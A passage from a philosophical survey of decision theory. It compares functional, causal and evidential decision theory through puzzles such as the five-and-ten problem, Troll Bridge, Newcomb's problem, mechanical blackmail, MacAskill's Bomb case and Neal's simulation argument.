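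Let L be a sentence equivalent to "if L is provable, then P". Suppose L is provable. Then "if L is provable, then P" is provable, and so is "L is provable", so P is provable. We are assuming that P is true if it is provable, so P is true. This argument proves, inside the system, that if L is provable then P, which is equivalent to L. So L is provable, and therefore P is too.

A participant in the forum discussion *Issue with the 5-10 problem* distinguishes this reasoning from the rule that anything follows from a contradiction. Step 3 relies on that rule, since taking the $10 "would" yield nothing only because the program doesn't take it. Step 5 relies on Löb's theorem, which applies because the program acts on what it proves, so a proof of S would make S true.

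A person who knows she will take the $10 can also have strange thoughts about the alternative. Demski and Garrabrant imagine her thinking that she would have to be blind to take the $5. This does no harm, because she still thinks that taking the $5 would be bad. The program, however, has an absurd belief about the better option, which it never takes, so it never discovers its mistake.

The example does not refute Yudkowsky and Soares's formula. An FDT agent with a suitable graph sets her output to "take $10", follows the arrows to a payoff of $10, and takes the money. But if she had to build the graph by proving conditionals about her own output, the graph could contain the same mistake the program made.

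### Attempts to block the bad proof

The program treats the bills unequally, because it takes the $5 if it finds a suitable proof and the $10 otherwise. Demski and Garrabrant consider changing it to accept any proof that settles both payoffs, and to look for short proofs first. The changed program quickly proves that each bill yields its face value, and takes the $10. In a more complicated universe, however, the correct proof may be very long, while a spurious one can stay short because it bypasses the complications. *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* raises the same concern about a program that checks an enormous but finite list of possible proofs, since its choice may depend on which proof comes first.

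One idea in the same discussion is to erase information about the agent before considering its options. People do something similar when they invent a decision problem. They describe a universe with a gap in it and then ask which agent should fill the gap. It is hard to decide what to erase, because an agent that keeps too much information can still prove what it will do, while one that erases too much may forget that a predictor's forecast depends on its choice.

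Another repair is the "chicken rule", under which the program takes the $10 as soon as it proves that it will take the $5. The program can easily prove from the code of its universe that taking the $10 yields $10. If it also proved that taking the $10 yields nothing, it could conclude that it won't take the $10, and the rule would make it do so at once. It would then have proved something false, which is impossible if its axioms are sound, so the rule blocks the bad proof in this problem.

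Adding a little uncertainty doesn't help much. If the program is 95% confident that it faces the five-and-ten problem, the same proof can still hold within that 95%. If the program could take the $10 only through a hardware fault, it may associate taking the $10 with being damaged, as the EDT agent did in the cosmic ray problem.

Demski and Garrabrant have more hope for random exploration, in which the agent occasionally tries each act and learns what happens. The agent must not be able to predict when it will explore, or it could treat those occasions as a separate case. But taking an act at random may have different results from taking it regularly. In their example, an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. The interviewer might overlook a single random theft but would never hire an agent that steals whenever it can.

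Newcomb's problem has the same feature. Suppose the predictor can foresee an agent's usual choice but not its random experiments. An agent that usually takes one box will then get $1,001,000 when it experiments with taking both. If it concludes that it should always take both, the predictor will foresee this and leave the opaque box empty, so the agent will get only $1,000.

### Probabilities for mathematical claims

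In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues developed logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved or refuted them. It works like a market in which traders buy and sell shares that pay $1 if a claim is true, and the share prices serve as probabilities. The algorithm sets the prices so that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. For example, if no efficient method can find a pattern in the digits of pi, the price of "this digit is 7" should settle near 10 cents long before anyone calculates the digit. As proofs come in, the price of each provable claim approaches $1, and in the limit the prices obey the laws of probability.

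In principle, this supplies much of what Dai left to his "mathematical intuition" subroutine, though the algorithm is far too slow to use. It also shows how probabilities can be reasonable before they are fully coherent, which weakens Schwarz's objection for agents who are still working out what they will do.

Logical induction does not explain how to suppose a known falsehood. If an agent never takes the $10, the price of "the agent takes the $10" falls towards zero. The agent can estimate what taking the $10 would bring by looking at bets conditional on taking it, but the market cancels those bets whenever the agent takes the $5. A trader who bets that taking the $10 would bring nothing therefore never loses money, and the market cannot correct the mistake. Exploration would settle a few of these bets, but it has the drawbacks already described.

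### Troll Bridge

Troll Bridge, a problem Demski has discussed at length, is harder to fix than the five-and-ten problem. An agent can stay where it is, which is worth 0, or cross a bridge, which is worth 10 if it crosses safely. If the agent crosses and the axioms it reasons with are inconsistent, a troll will destroy the bridge, and the agent will get −10. The axioms are in fact consistent, so crossing would be safe. The agent crosses only if it can prove that crossing is worth 10.

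1. Suppose the agent can prove that crossing is worth −10, and that it crosses anyway.
2. It must then also have proved that crossing is worth 10. Together, the two proofs imply that it does not cross.
3. But it can check its own calculation and prove that it does cross, so its axioms are inconsistent.
4. The troll therefore destroys the bridge, and crossing really is worth −10.
5. So if "crossing is worth −10" is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, it is provable.

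The agent stays. The chicken rule worked in the five-and-ten problem because the agent could also prove the true payoff, so the bad proof would have given it a contradiction. Here it can't prove that crossing is worth 10, because it would first have to prove that its own axioms are consistent. Kurt Gödel showed that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. For the same reason, the agent can't prove that it will stay, so the chicken rule never applies.

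The forum post *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* had used a similar universe to challenge Garrabrant's conjecture about using proof length to identify genuine counterfactuals. In the post's universe, choosing 1 pays 10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it isn't, while any other choice pays 5. The post argues that a statement can pass the proposed test without being a counterfactual consequence of the agent's choice, and that we should trust our intuition about this.

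Logical induction does not remove the problem. A logical inductor eventually assigns high probability to whatever its axioms prove, so an agent that uses one will also expect the bridge to collapse if it crosses. Exploration can make the problem worse. Suppose the troll also destroys the bridge whenever the agent crosses at random. An agent that starts out expecting a collapse will cross only at random, see the bridge collapse every time, and never learn that a deliberate crossing would have been safe.

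An agent that stays off the bridge because crossing would be evidence that its axioms are inconsistent is like someone who refuses to smoke because smoking is evidence of the lesion. The agent can't prove that its axioms are consistent, but staying off the bridge doesn't make them consistent. An FDT theorist who recommends smoking should therefore want the agent to cross, and needs an account of counterpossibles that allows it to.

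### Supposing that one is a different kind of agent

Schwarz asks why FDT needs impossible suppositions when an agent could instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in this problem." This supposition is consistent, because some possible agents do choose A. Those agents might not follow FDT, but Schwarz doesn't see why that should matter.

Yudkowsky and Soares reject a similar proposal, which they call FDT′. An agent who followed it would consider what would happen if she used each of a list of other decision functions, and then imitate the best. They object that the predictor has modelled d, the function she actually uses. For the prediction to match her imagined act, she must suppose that everyone who predicts d predicts it as though it behaved like the other function. She must then suppose a different output for d, which the proposal was meant to avoid.

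If the agent had used a function other than d all along, a predictor who studied her would have modelled that function. The objection assumes that the predictor would still have modelled d. The agent can suppose that she uses another function without supposing anything impossible. An agent who follows updateless CDT makes this kind of supposition, and she both takes one box and smokes.

Yudkowsky and Soares's objection is stronger in the twin prisoner's dilemma, where her twin would still use d if the agent's function were changed. To recommend cooperation, FDT's defenders need to suppose that d itself gives a different output. They do not need to suppose this in Newcomb's problem or the smoking lesion, provided that the predictor studied the agent herself.

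### Does CDT need impossible suppositions too?

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that CDT agents also imagine impossible things, such as an infallible predictor making a mistake. They add that a CDT agent imagines her act changing while the output of her decision function stays the same.

Schwarz denies the second charge. He says that when we consider what would happen if she took one box, we imagine her decision function outputting "one box" while the contents of the box stay the same. This is possible if the predictor can make mistakes.

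CDT has more trouble if the world is deterministic, so that the past and the laws of nature together settle every act. Fusco (2023), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, responds to a challenge from Arif Ahmed and Adam Elga based on two bets. In each, the agent chooses whether to raise her hand. Let D be a set of deterministic laws that she is, say, 90% sure are correct. Let H be the claim that the distant past was of a kind that, under D, leads to her raising her hand. With illustrative prizes, the bets are:

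| Bet on the laws | D is true | D is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise her hand | $1,000 | $0 |
| Keep it down | $0 | $1,000 |

| Bet on the past | H is true | H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise her hand | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Keep it down | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

It seems obvious that she should raise her hand in the first bet, since she is confident that D is true. The second bet is a version of Newcomb's problem. A CDT agent keeps her hand down because she can't affect the distant past.

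She can't justify both choices by one consistent way of supposing. If D and H are both true, she raises her hand, so when she supposes that she keeps it down, she must also suppose that D or H is false. If she holds the laws fixed, D is 90% likely whatever she does, so H is at least 90% likely if she raises her hand and at most 10% likely if she doesn't. In the second bet, raising it is worth at least $900,000 and keeping it down at most $101,000, so she should raise it, which amounts to one-boxing.

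Now suppose she holds the past fixed, and let h be the probability of H. If she raises her hand, D can be true only if H is, so her chance of winning the first bet is at most h. If she keeps it down, D must be false whenever H is true, so her chance of winning is at least h. She therefore never prefers to bet on laws she firmly believes. She could avoid this result by allowing D and H both to be true while her hand stays down, but that would be a contradiction. Elga proved that, without such contradictions, no single probability function supports both choices for every size of prize.

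Fusco replies that the agent need not use the same probabilities in both bets by the time she acts. In her example, an agent in Hoboken, New Jersey, can stay there or take a free bus to Secaucus. A very accurate predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if he expected the agent to stay, or $15 in Secaucus if he expected her to go. The agent begins 75% confident that the predictor expected her to stay, so staying is worth $7.50 and going $3.75. On a standard version of CDT, she leans towards staying, which makes her more confident that the money is in Hoboken.

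In a second problem, another predictor has put $20 in the agent's bank account if the predictor expected her to stay, and there is also $5 waiting in Secaucus. The agent now leans towards going, because that gains her $5 whatever is in her account. As she leans towards going, she becomes more confident that the predictor foresaw it. She began with the same probabilities in both problems but ends up with different ones. Fusco argues that the same can happen in the bets on the laws and the past, so Elga's proof does not show that CDT fails.

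This is a good answer to the proof as it stands, but changing the agent's probabilities isn't enough. The argument about holding the past fixed works for every value of h, so however confident she becomes that she will raise her hand, she never prefers to bet on the laws. The New Jersey predictors can be wrong, so the agent can hold a prediction fixed while she supposes either journey, but she can't do the same with D and H. Fusco says her approach doesn't have to settle whether the past or the laws would have been different if the agent had acted otherwise, a question Cian Dorr raised in 2016. If so, a causal decision theorist still has to explain what the agent should suppose in the first bet.

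In 2016, Joyce argued instead that if D is true, one of the agent's options is not really open to her, although she doesn't know which, so she has no genuine decision to make. He concluded that she should consider only the cases in which D is false, even if they are unlikely. This avoids the contradiction, but in the first bet she would then keep her hand down and bet against laws she is 90% sure of.

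So CDT also faces the problem of impossible suppositions, but in unusual bets whose payoffs depend on the laws of nature or the exact state of the distant past. Whenever an FDT agent compares two options, even $5 and $10, she has to suppose that a function gives an output it doesn't give.

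## Do agents who follow these theories do better?

Yudkowsky and Soares accept FDT without a full account of impossible suppositions because they think agents who follow it get more of what they want. They call this the argument from utility. They think the arguments from precommitment and from the value of information also depend on it, since committing oneself in advance or avoiding information is worthwhile only if it brings more utility. They add that anyone would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter followed FDT. They suggest it would be strange if parents had to hide the correct theory of rationality from their children for the children's own good.

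Yudkowsky and Soares also expect a correct theory to endorse its own use. A CDT agent who could rewrite her decision procedure would stop using CDT for future problems, but would keep it for any problem in which the predictor had already made a prediction. Simon Burgess and James Joyce accept this kind of inconsistency over time as rational. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer to reserve the word "rational" for procedures that the best theory of choice endorses.

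Two-boxers can admit that one-boxers end up with more money. They usually reply that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrational people, so the payoffs don't show which choice is rational.

### When is a decision problem fair?

Yudkowsky and Soares concede that someone could rig a problem to reward any rule, however silly. They imagine an "alphabetical decision theory", which tells an agent to take whichever option comes first in the alphabet. If a predictor pays only people who follow this rule, they will do well, but that is no reason to adopt it. A mind reader could also pay $1,000,000 only to people who follow EDT, or only to people who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

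To set such cases aside, they call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in that problem. They count Newcomb's problem as fair because the predictor pays anyone who predictably takes one box, whatever their reasons. They have not managed to construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT does worse than a rival theory.

Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they can't yet define fairness formally, and a footnote illustrates the difficulty. The organiser of a game has a copy of an FDT agent and punishes any player who acts as the copy does. For example, each player might press a red or a blue button and pay $100 for matching the copy. The copy presses whatever the FDT agent presses, so the FDT agent always pays, while a CDT agent might not. The game seems fair by the informal definition, because the organiser looks only at which button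 each player presses. Yudkowsky and Soares still consider it unfair to the FDT agent. They would compare her result with that of a CDT agent who plays against a copy of herself, but they don't know how to convert problems in this way in general. They conclude that they don't yet know whether FDT is the optimal theory, or even how to define optimality formally.

Schwarz objects that the word "depends" is ambiguous. If it means that the agent's behaviour is evidence of the outcome, EDT will often do better than FDT in fair problems. If it means causal dependence, Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because the payoff also depends on what is in the opaque box, which the agent can't control. He can vaguely see a reading on which FDT agents do better in the long run in many, though not all, fair problems, but he thinks that reading is tailored to FDT.

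In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill argues that an appeal to expected utility assumes the answer, because defenders of CDT say that two-boxing has the higher expected utility and defenders of EDT say the same of one-boxing. The money agents take home is a more neutral measure, but one still has to decide which agents to compare.

### Whose results count?

Yudkowsky and Soares take a case called mechanical blackmail from Soares and Fallenstein. A blackmailer has information that would cost both her and the agent $1,000,000 if it came out. She writes a program that will publish it unless the agent sends her $1,000 within 24 hours. She can't stop the program once it is running, so she starts it only if she predicts the agent will pay. The agent receives the program's letter. Paying prevents the loss here, whereas in XOR blackmail it achieved nothing.

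EDT and CDT agents would rather lose $1,000 than $1,000,000, so they pay. An FDT agent considers what the blackmailer would have predicted for each output. If her function outputs "pay", the blackmailer starts the program and she loses $1,000. If it outputs "refuse", a perfect predictor never starts it.

Now suppose that the blackmailer sometimes mistakes a refuser for a payer. Let e be the rate of these false positives, and suppose that she threatens everyone who would pay:

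Pay: −$1,000

Refuse: e × (−$1,000,000)

Refusing is better if e is below 0.1%. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of 0.09%, where refusing costs $900 on average. They then say that the agent would pay at 0.011%, but refusing would cost only $110 at that rate. They must have meant something like 0.11%, which gives $1,100.

An FDT agent doesn't refuse every threat. If the blackmailer threatens only a proportion h of the people who would pay, paying costs h × $1,000 on average, so refusing is better only if e is less than a thousandth of h. A blackmailer who chooses her victims at random threatens payers and refusers equally often, so e equals h, and an FDT agent pays her.

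Imagine a million agents who would pay and a million who would refuse, with e at 0.09%:

| | Payers | Refusers |
|---|---|---|
| Number who receive the letter | 1,000,000 | 900 |
| Loss for each agent who receives it | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Average loss for the whole group | $1,000 | $900 |

Payers do far better among agents who are holding the letter, but refusers do slightly better across the whole population. Schwarz agrees that purely selfish FDT agents often have the better population average, but he doubts that this is the right test of a theory. He would rather compare the theories' results across a wide range of decision problems, however the agents came to face them. Selfish CDT agents generally do better on that test, though he says he can't prove that it is the better one.

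An engineer choosing an agent's decision rule would ask which rule will bring the agent the most utility over its lifetime. That rule may not be the one whose followers do best on average. In the smoking lesion problem, people who refrain are healthier on average than people who smoke, but designing an agent to refrain wouldn't make it any healthier. In mechanical blackmail, the blackmailer responds to the rule itself, so the engineer should build an agent that refuses as long as e is below 0.1%.

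The best theory for the daughter to follow also depends on the world she lives in. Schwarz imagines someone who gives FDT agents only bad options. MacAskill says he would hope that his daughter followed EDT if she might have a gene that causes cancer, but CDT if he knew she didn't have it. His example shows a weakness in the argument about the beloved daughter, which relies on what would be good news. FDT's defenders reject that standard when an EDT agent uses it to give up smoking.

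MacAskill also distinguishes a standard for judging acts from a procedure for choosing them. In chess, checkmate settles who has won, but a player who wants to win follows other rules, such as not bringing her queen out too early. He reads Yudkowsky and Soares as mostly asking which procedure would serve an agent best over her life, whereas CDT and EDT are standards for judging acts. He argues that if procedures are what matter, the best one will be a collection of rules of thumb, because nobody has time to do the calculations that any of the three theories requires.

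In his comments on the critique, Demski replied that one can judge an algorithm's outputs one at a time by asking what it should return for a particular input. The difficulty of running the whole procedure then matters much less. He also pointed out that if CDT and EDT agents could choose a decision procedure for later problems, they would pick FDT over their own theories in many of the cases Yudkowsky and Soares discuss, while an FDT agent would keep FDT. This supports FDT as a rule to adopt in advance, but a causal decision theorist can accept that and still judge the act by what it causes once the letter has arrived.

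### A visible bomb

MacAskill devised a case called Bomb to show how much an FDT agent may give up. The agent must take one of two open boxes. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. Left contains a bomb, and if the agent takes Left, she will slowly burn to death. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent and put the bomb in Left if and only if the predictor expected her to take Right. The predictor errs only once in a trillion trillion (10²⁴) cases. She left a note saying that she had predicted Right and so had put the bomb in Left. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never face another predictor, so she can't gain a useful reputation from her choice.

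CDT and EDT agents pay the $100. MacAskill says that an FDT agent takes Left, knowing that it will kill her. Suppose that the prediction concerns how she responds to a visible bomb, and that she takes Left if there is no bomb. Let D be the amount, in dollars, at which she values escaping this death. Before the prediction, her policies for a visible bomb have these expected costs:

Take Left: 10⁻²⁴ × D

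Take Right: almost exactly $100

Left is the better policy unless D is more than $10²⁶. If she values her life at $1,000,000, as in the earlier problems, that policy costs her a tiny fraction of a cent on average. People who drive across town to save $100 accept a far greater risk of death than this policy carries.

MacAskill bases his objection on a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent who is certain of the outcome of each act should choose the act with the best outcome. He thinks any plausible decision theory must respect this principle, and he considers FDT's advice in Bomb worse than the most implausible advice of EDT or CDT. MacAskill answers the objection that a good Bayesian is never certain of anything empirical by saying that an agent may be certain of her evidence, and that a similar principle would cover near-certainty.

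Demski rejects the principle for cases like this one and defends prior optimality, taking the probabilities that define the problem as the prior. He compares the objection to a gambler's complaint about losing a good bet, one with odds of a trillion trillion to one in his favour. If MacAskill had described only a bomb in Left and a $100 charge for Right, an FDT agent would take Right. But MacAskill also mentions a predictor and her error rate, which brings in all the cases in which she left no bomb. Demski thinks anyone who poses a decision problem should specify how agents come to face it, and then judge agents by how they do across the whole set-up.

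Game theorists draw a similar distinction between a strategy that is best for the game as a whole and one that is also best from each later point onwards, including points the player will almost never reach. FDT requires only the first, while Guaranteed Payoffs also requires the strategy to be best from the point where the agent sees the bomb.

The agent differs from the gambler in an important way, because he has already lost his money, while she can still save her life for $100. A defender of FDT will answer that an agent who would save herself at this point would almost always have had to pay. That is true, but it matters only to someone who already accepts prior optimality.

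MacAskill objects to prior optimality with a choice between sandwiches. Suppose your prior was that you prefer avocado to hummus, but you have since tasted both and prefer hummus. He claims that, judged by your prior, you should still order avocado. Demski replies that you use the prior to rank policies, and that "order whichever I turn out to like" ranks above "always order avocado". This answers the sandwich example but not Bomb, where the best policy by the prior requires the agent to take the worse box.

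### What did the simulation see?

The predictor's note makes the problem ambiguous. It reports the result of the simulation, so the simulated agent can't have read it unless the predictor first wrote a false copy. One commenter on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* distinguished two versions of the problem.

In one version, the simulated agent sees no bomb. She takes Left, so the box is left empty unless the predictor makes a mistake. The prediction depends on how the agent responds to an empty box, and her response to a bomb affects only her own survival. The best policy is to take Left if it is empty and Right if it contains a bomb, which costs $100 once in 10²⁴ cases. FDT and UDT agents therefore pay the $100 when they see a bomb, and they do not violate Guaranteed Payoffs.

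In the other version, the simulated agent sees a bomb too, presumably with a false note. The calculation above then applies, and Left is the better policy. But an agent looking at a bomb can't tell whether she is real or simulated. If she cares only about herself, she may reason that she should take Right, because Left will burn her if she is real, and her choice makes no difference to her if she is a simulation that ends once she has chosen.

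UDT does not allow this reasoning, because it assigns utility to complete histories of the world without marking which person in a history is "me". The commenter concluded that UDT makes an agent care about her copies. This might suit an artificial agent, but people seem to have selfish values that don't extend to their copies. Another commenter answered that even a selfish person would want to commit to Left before opening her eyes. The first replied that she has made no such commitment, and the second agreed that in that case it would be rational to take Right.

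A commenter also questioned the predictor's record. If an agent who would take Left finds a bomb there, she has more reason to think she was misinformed than that she has met the one error in 10²⁴. Such doubts change the calculation even before she looks. Suppose she gives a one-in-a-million chance that the predictor just tossed a coin. A policy of taking Left then has a one-in-two-million chance of killing her, so it is better than paying $100 only if she values her life at less than about $200 million. An FDT agent with ordinary doubts about what people tell her might well pay the $100.

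### Blackmail for a dollar

Schwarz tests the same disagreement with a case in which giving in to a threat costs only $1. The agent can pay a blackmailer that amount to keep secret an indiscretion that would ruin her if it became public. The blackmailer predicts who will pay extremely reliably, though not infallibly. The agent is certain that she will never face a similar situation again, so refusing can't deter anyone. Schwarz thinks she would be insane not to pay, because she can no longer avoid the threat. He grants that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

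According to one commenter, no FDT agent would face this choice, because the blackmailer would have left her alone. That is true only if the blackmailer predicts perfectly, and Schwarz had allowed for mistakes. Another commenter pointed out that an FDT agent does pay if the demand is small enough compared with the error rate. If ruin costs her $1,000,000 and the blackmailer threatens everyone who would pay, she refuses a $1 demand only if he mistakenly threatens fewer than one in a million of those who would refuse. Schwarz replied that a blackmailer this accurate is still possible, which is all his objection requires. But readers who hear "extremely reliable" may imagine an error rate of about 1%. Refusing would then cost $10,000 on average, and an FDT agent would pay the $1.

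The Less Wrong user dxu argued that an agent who receives a threat shouldn't assume that she is real, because if she refuses, she is very probably a hypothetical version of herself in a situation that almost never arises. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical. If the blackmailer literally simulates her victims, dxu's suggestion is a serious possibility, as in Bomb. Otherwise dxu's argument repeats FDT's way of supposing a different output, which Schwarz has already rejected.

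Another example in the comments involves no threat. In Schwarz's reconstruction, Alice gives Fred $20 on Monday and asks for $9 back on Friday. She can't make him return it, but she convinces him that before paying she had worked out what FDT would recommend on Friday. It recommended returning the $9, which amused her so much that she gave him $20 instead of $10. An FDT agent in Fred's place compares the $11 left after returning the $9 with the $10 he would otherwise have received, and hands over the $9 even though he already has the $20. The case has the same structure as Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, but without a million dollars to make the policy attractive.

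### Procreation

In all these cases, an FDT agent gives something up because of what somebody predicted about her. She can also do worse without a prediction, as in Schwarz's Procreation case. An agent is deciding whether to have children. She knows they would make her life miserable, but she would much rather have a miserable life than never have existed. She has reason to believe her father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, he would probably not have had her, so FDT recommends that she have children. A CDT agent in her position stays childless and has a much better life.

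Suppose a happy life is worth 100 to her, a miserable one 60 and not existing 0. Let s be the probability that her father's choice depended on the same output as hers. Having children is worth 60 to her, and staying childless is worth (1 − s) × 100, so an FDT agent has children if s is more than 0.4.

One commenter argued that the story is impossible. If the father's existence, unlike the agent's, did not depend on his own choice, he had no reason to accept a miserable life. If it did depend on his choice, because his father had also followed FDT, the same question arises for the grandfather, and so on back to an ancestor who had no reason to have children. Schwarz replied that the agent has reason to believe her father faced the same choice but may be wrong. This makes the story possible, but an agent who follows the argument back through her ancestors should lower s.

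Another commenter thought the comparison unfair, because the CDT agent chooses between misery and a good life, while the FDT agent chooses between misery and not existing. Two-boxers make much the same complaint about Newcomb's problem, where one-boxers usually choose between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, while two-boxers usually choose between nothing and $1,000. An FDT theorist who dismisses this complaint in Newcomb's problem needs a reason to accept it here.

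In Procreation, the father follows FDT whatever theory his child follows, as the copy does in the button game. The CDT agent exists only because her father followed FDT. If he had followed CDT, he would have stayed childless. If each agent's father instead shares her theory, the FDT agent gets 60 and the CDT agent gets 0.

Schwarz's wider point holds despite this reply. An FDT agent considers what would happen if FDT recommended something else, including the effects of other people following FDT. An engineer designing only the daughter couldn't change what the father did, so she would do better to build an agent who stays childless.

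### A policy-maker's measure

Sjölander complains that philosophers often claim that one decision theory does better than another without defining what it is to do better. His own measure is that of a policy-maker who could make a whole population adopt a theory, perhaps through education. Let U(d) be the utility that a person would have if the population's decision theory were set to d. A theory's score is the average over the population:

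Score of theory d = E(U(d))

Sjölander's versions of EDT and CDT both rank acts by population averages. He proposes personal decision theory (PDT), on which each agent chooses the act with the highest expected utility for her in particular. Suppose that 70% of people would do well only if they smoked and 30% only if they didn't, and that doing well counts as 1 and doing badly as 0. The average is 0.7 if everyone follows CDT, because they all smoke, and 1 if everyone follows PDT, because each person does what suits her.

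He proves that no theory scores higher than PDT if agents have correct beliefs about whatever their theory requires them to calculate, and if an agent's decision theory affects her utility only through the act it leads her to choose. Under the same assumptions, CDT scores at least as high as EDT.

PDT's optimality depends mostly on the assumption that the agent's beliefs are correct. A PDT agent with correct beliefs knows exactly what she would get from each act, while Sjölander's CDT agent uses only averages. PDT's optimality is therefore close to a restatement of Guaranteed Payoffs. Causal decision theorists usually let an agent use what she knows about herself, and Sjölander suspects that some of them already had something like PDT in mind.

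Newcomb's problem breaks the other assumption, because the predictor may respond to the agent's decision theory as well as to facts such as her age or education. A theory can then affect what is in the opaque box without doing so through the agent's act. PDT agents take both boxes for the same reason as CDT agents. With the usual prizes, a theory's score is:

$1,000 × (proportion who take both boxes) + $1,000,000 × (proportion predicted to take one)

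Let Δ be the amount by which choosing CDT instead of EDT raises the probability of a two-boxing prediction. If EDT agents take one box, EDT scores higher than CDT or PDT by Δ × $1,000,000 − $1,000, which is $979,000 when Δ is 0.98.

Sjölander does not assess FDT, but his result extends to it. He assumes that the predictor treats two theories alike if they recommend the same act to everyone, so any theory that makes everyone take one box scores the same as EDT. If smoking is harmless and everyone enjoys it, any theory that makes everyone smoke scores the same as CDT in the smoking lesion. By this measure, FDT matches the better of the two standard theories in each problem, as long as Δ is above 0.1%. This is good evidence for the argument from utility, though only by the standard of someone choosing a theory for a whole population.

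Agents whose theory tells them to randomise can sometimes earn even more. Suppose the predictor fills the opaque box for anyone she thinks is at least as likely to take one box as two. An agent who tosses a fair coin then always finds the million and averages $1,000,500. An FDT agent could also toss the coin, if the problem allowed it.

### Competition between theories

In evolution, agents with different theories compete within one population, whereas a policy-maker changes everyone's theory at once. Noah Topper pitted FDT against other theories in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* and published the code. He also applied FDT to more classical game theory problems, where it performed well, and argued that its potential to outperform other theories is robust.

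How well FDT does in a contest of this kind depends heavily on what the agents know about one another. Suppose that FDT and CDT agents meet at random and play the prisoner's dilemma for the payoffs used earlier ($1,000,000 each if both cooperate, $1,000 each if both defect, and $1,001,000 for a lone defector). If half the population follows FDT, the average payoffs are:

| | FDT agents | CDT agents |
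|---|---|---|
| Agents can recognise each other's theory | $500,500 | $1,000 |
| Agents cannot recognise it | $500,000 | $501,000 |

When agents can recognise each other, FDT agents cooperate among themselves and defect against everyone else. They do better than CDT agents no matter how rare they are, so their share of the population grows.

When agents can't tell which theory the other player follows, an FDT agent's choice depends on f, the proportion of FDT agents in the population. She expects f × $1,000,000 if her function outputs "cooperate" and $1,000 if it outputs "defect", so she cooperates as long as f is above 0.1%. CDT agents then earn exactly $1,000 more than she does, because they take advantage of her cooperation. If more successful agents leave more descendants, f falls to about 0.1%, where FDT agents start to defect and everyone earns $1,000. A population of only FDT agents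 would be a thousand times richer than one of only CDT agents, but CDT agents could invade it.

Schwarz suggests that evolution could have produced cooperation by changing what agents want instead of how they decide. In his version of the prisoner's dilemma, each prisoner gets one year if both stay silent and five years if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. A CDT agent who cares equally about both sentences looks at the total. If the other prisoner stays silent, the total is two years if she also stays silent and ten if she confesses. If the other confesses, the total is ten years whatever she does. Staying silent never raises the total and may lower it, so she stays silent. Similarly, an agent who is too proud to give in to blackmail doesn't need FDT to refuse to pay. Schwarz would build a CDT agent who cares what happens to others. It would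 still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he accepts this because the problem practically never arises in a world like ours.

A commenter objected that this abandons the distinction between an agent's goals and her strategy for achieving them. It also doesn't protect cooperators from exploitation. In the dollar version of the game, an agent who cares equally about both players cooperates even with someone she knows will defect, because that produces a total of $1,001,000 instead of $2,000. If such agents can't choose whom they meet, they will keep cooperating however rare they become, and CDT agents who care only about themselves will out-earn them. FDT agents, by contrast, stop cooperating when their share of the population falls to 0.1%.

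## Can causal or evidential theories reach the same answers?

An agent can take one box and smoke without following FDT. Agents who follow updateless CDT do both when the predictor has studied them in person. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several other ways to get both answers from causal or evidential decision theory, none of which requires the agent to suppose that a function gives a different output. The proposals differ in which predictors they work for and in what the agent has to believe or want.

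### A CDT agent who might be the simulation

Neal recommends taking both boxes if the predictor relies on statistics, but only one if it is nearly perfect. He thinks a nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate the participant's thoughts and surroundings. He assumes functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on how a system works, not what it is made of. A good enough simulation would then be conscious and have the same thoughts as the participant. A participant who knows how the predictor works therefore can't tell whether she is the person or the simulation.

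Taking one box instead of two has a different effect in each case:

| | Effect on the real participant's money |
|---|---|
| She is the real participant | She loses $1,000 |
| She is the simulation | The predictor fills the opaque box, a gain of $1,000,000 |

Suppose she thinks the two cases equally likely and wants the real participant to have the money, whichever of them she is. As a CDT agent, she values one-boxing over two-boxing by:

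0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

She takes one box, and would do so even if she thought she had only a 0.1% chance of being the simulation. She supposes that her choice affects either her act or the prediction, without knowing which, whereas an FDT agent supposes that a single choice settles both.

An EDT agent in the same position values one-boxing R × $999,000 more than two-boxing, where R is the predictor's accuracy. With a near-perfect predictor, this is about twice the CDT figure. Neal attributes this difference to the participant existing twice. A CDT agent counts the effect of one choice, while an EDT agent also expects her counterpart to choose as she does.

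The CDT argument fails if the simulated participant doesn't care what happens to the real one. The predictor will presumably switch the simulation off once she has chosen, so if she is the simulation, her choice won't affect her. She should therefore choose as if she were real and take both boxes. Neal finds such indifference bizarre and perhaps incoherent. He argues that a person changes from minute to minute, so someone who cared only about "me" in this narrow sense would have no reason to care about her own future. But a selfish participant can reply that her future self will remember being her, while the real participant won't remember being the simulation.

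Neal also doubts that anyone could build this predictor for human beings. Quantum physics rules out a perfect copy of a person's physical state, although a copy of its coarser features might be enough. If the simulation were not conscious, the participant would know that she was real, and Neal thinks she should then take both boxes.

Where its assumptions hold, the argument gives the answer people want in both problems. A CDT agent takes only one box in Newcomb's problem, and it smokes in the smoking lesion because nobody simulates it there. The argument also extends to transparent boxes if the predictor simulates how the agent responds to a full box. An agent who sees the million might be inside that simulation, where taking both boxes would cost the real participant $999,000.

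A predictor who runs several simulations creates a further difficulty. Neal considers one who runs three imperfect simulations and goes by the majority. A simulated participant then affects the prediction only if the other two disagree. Suppose that every instance of the participant, real or simulated, takes one box with probability p. To someone who could be any of the four, one-boxing is worth more than two-boxing by:

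0.75 × 2p(1 − p) × $1,000,000 − 0.25 × $1,000

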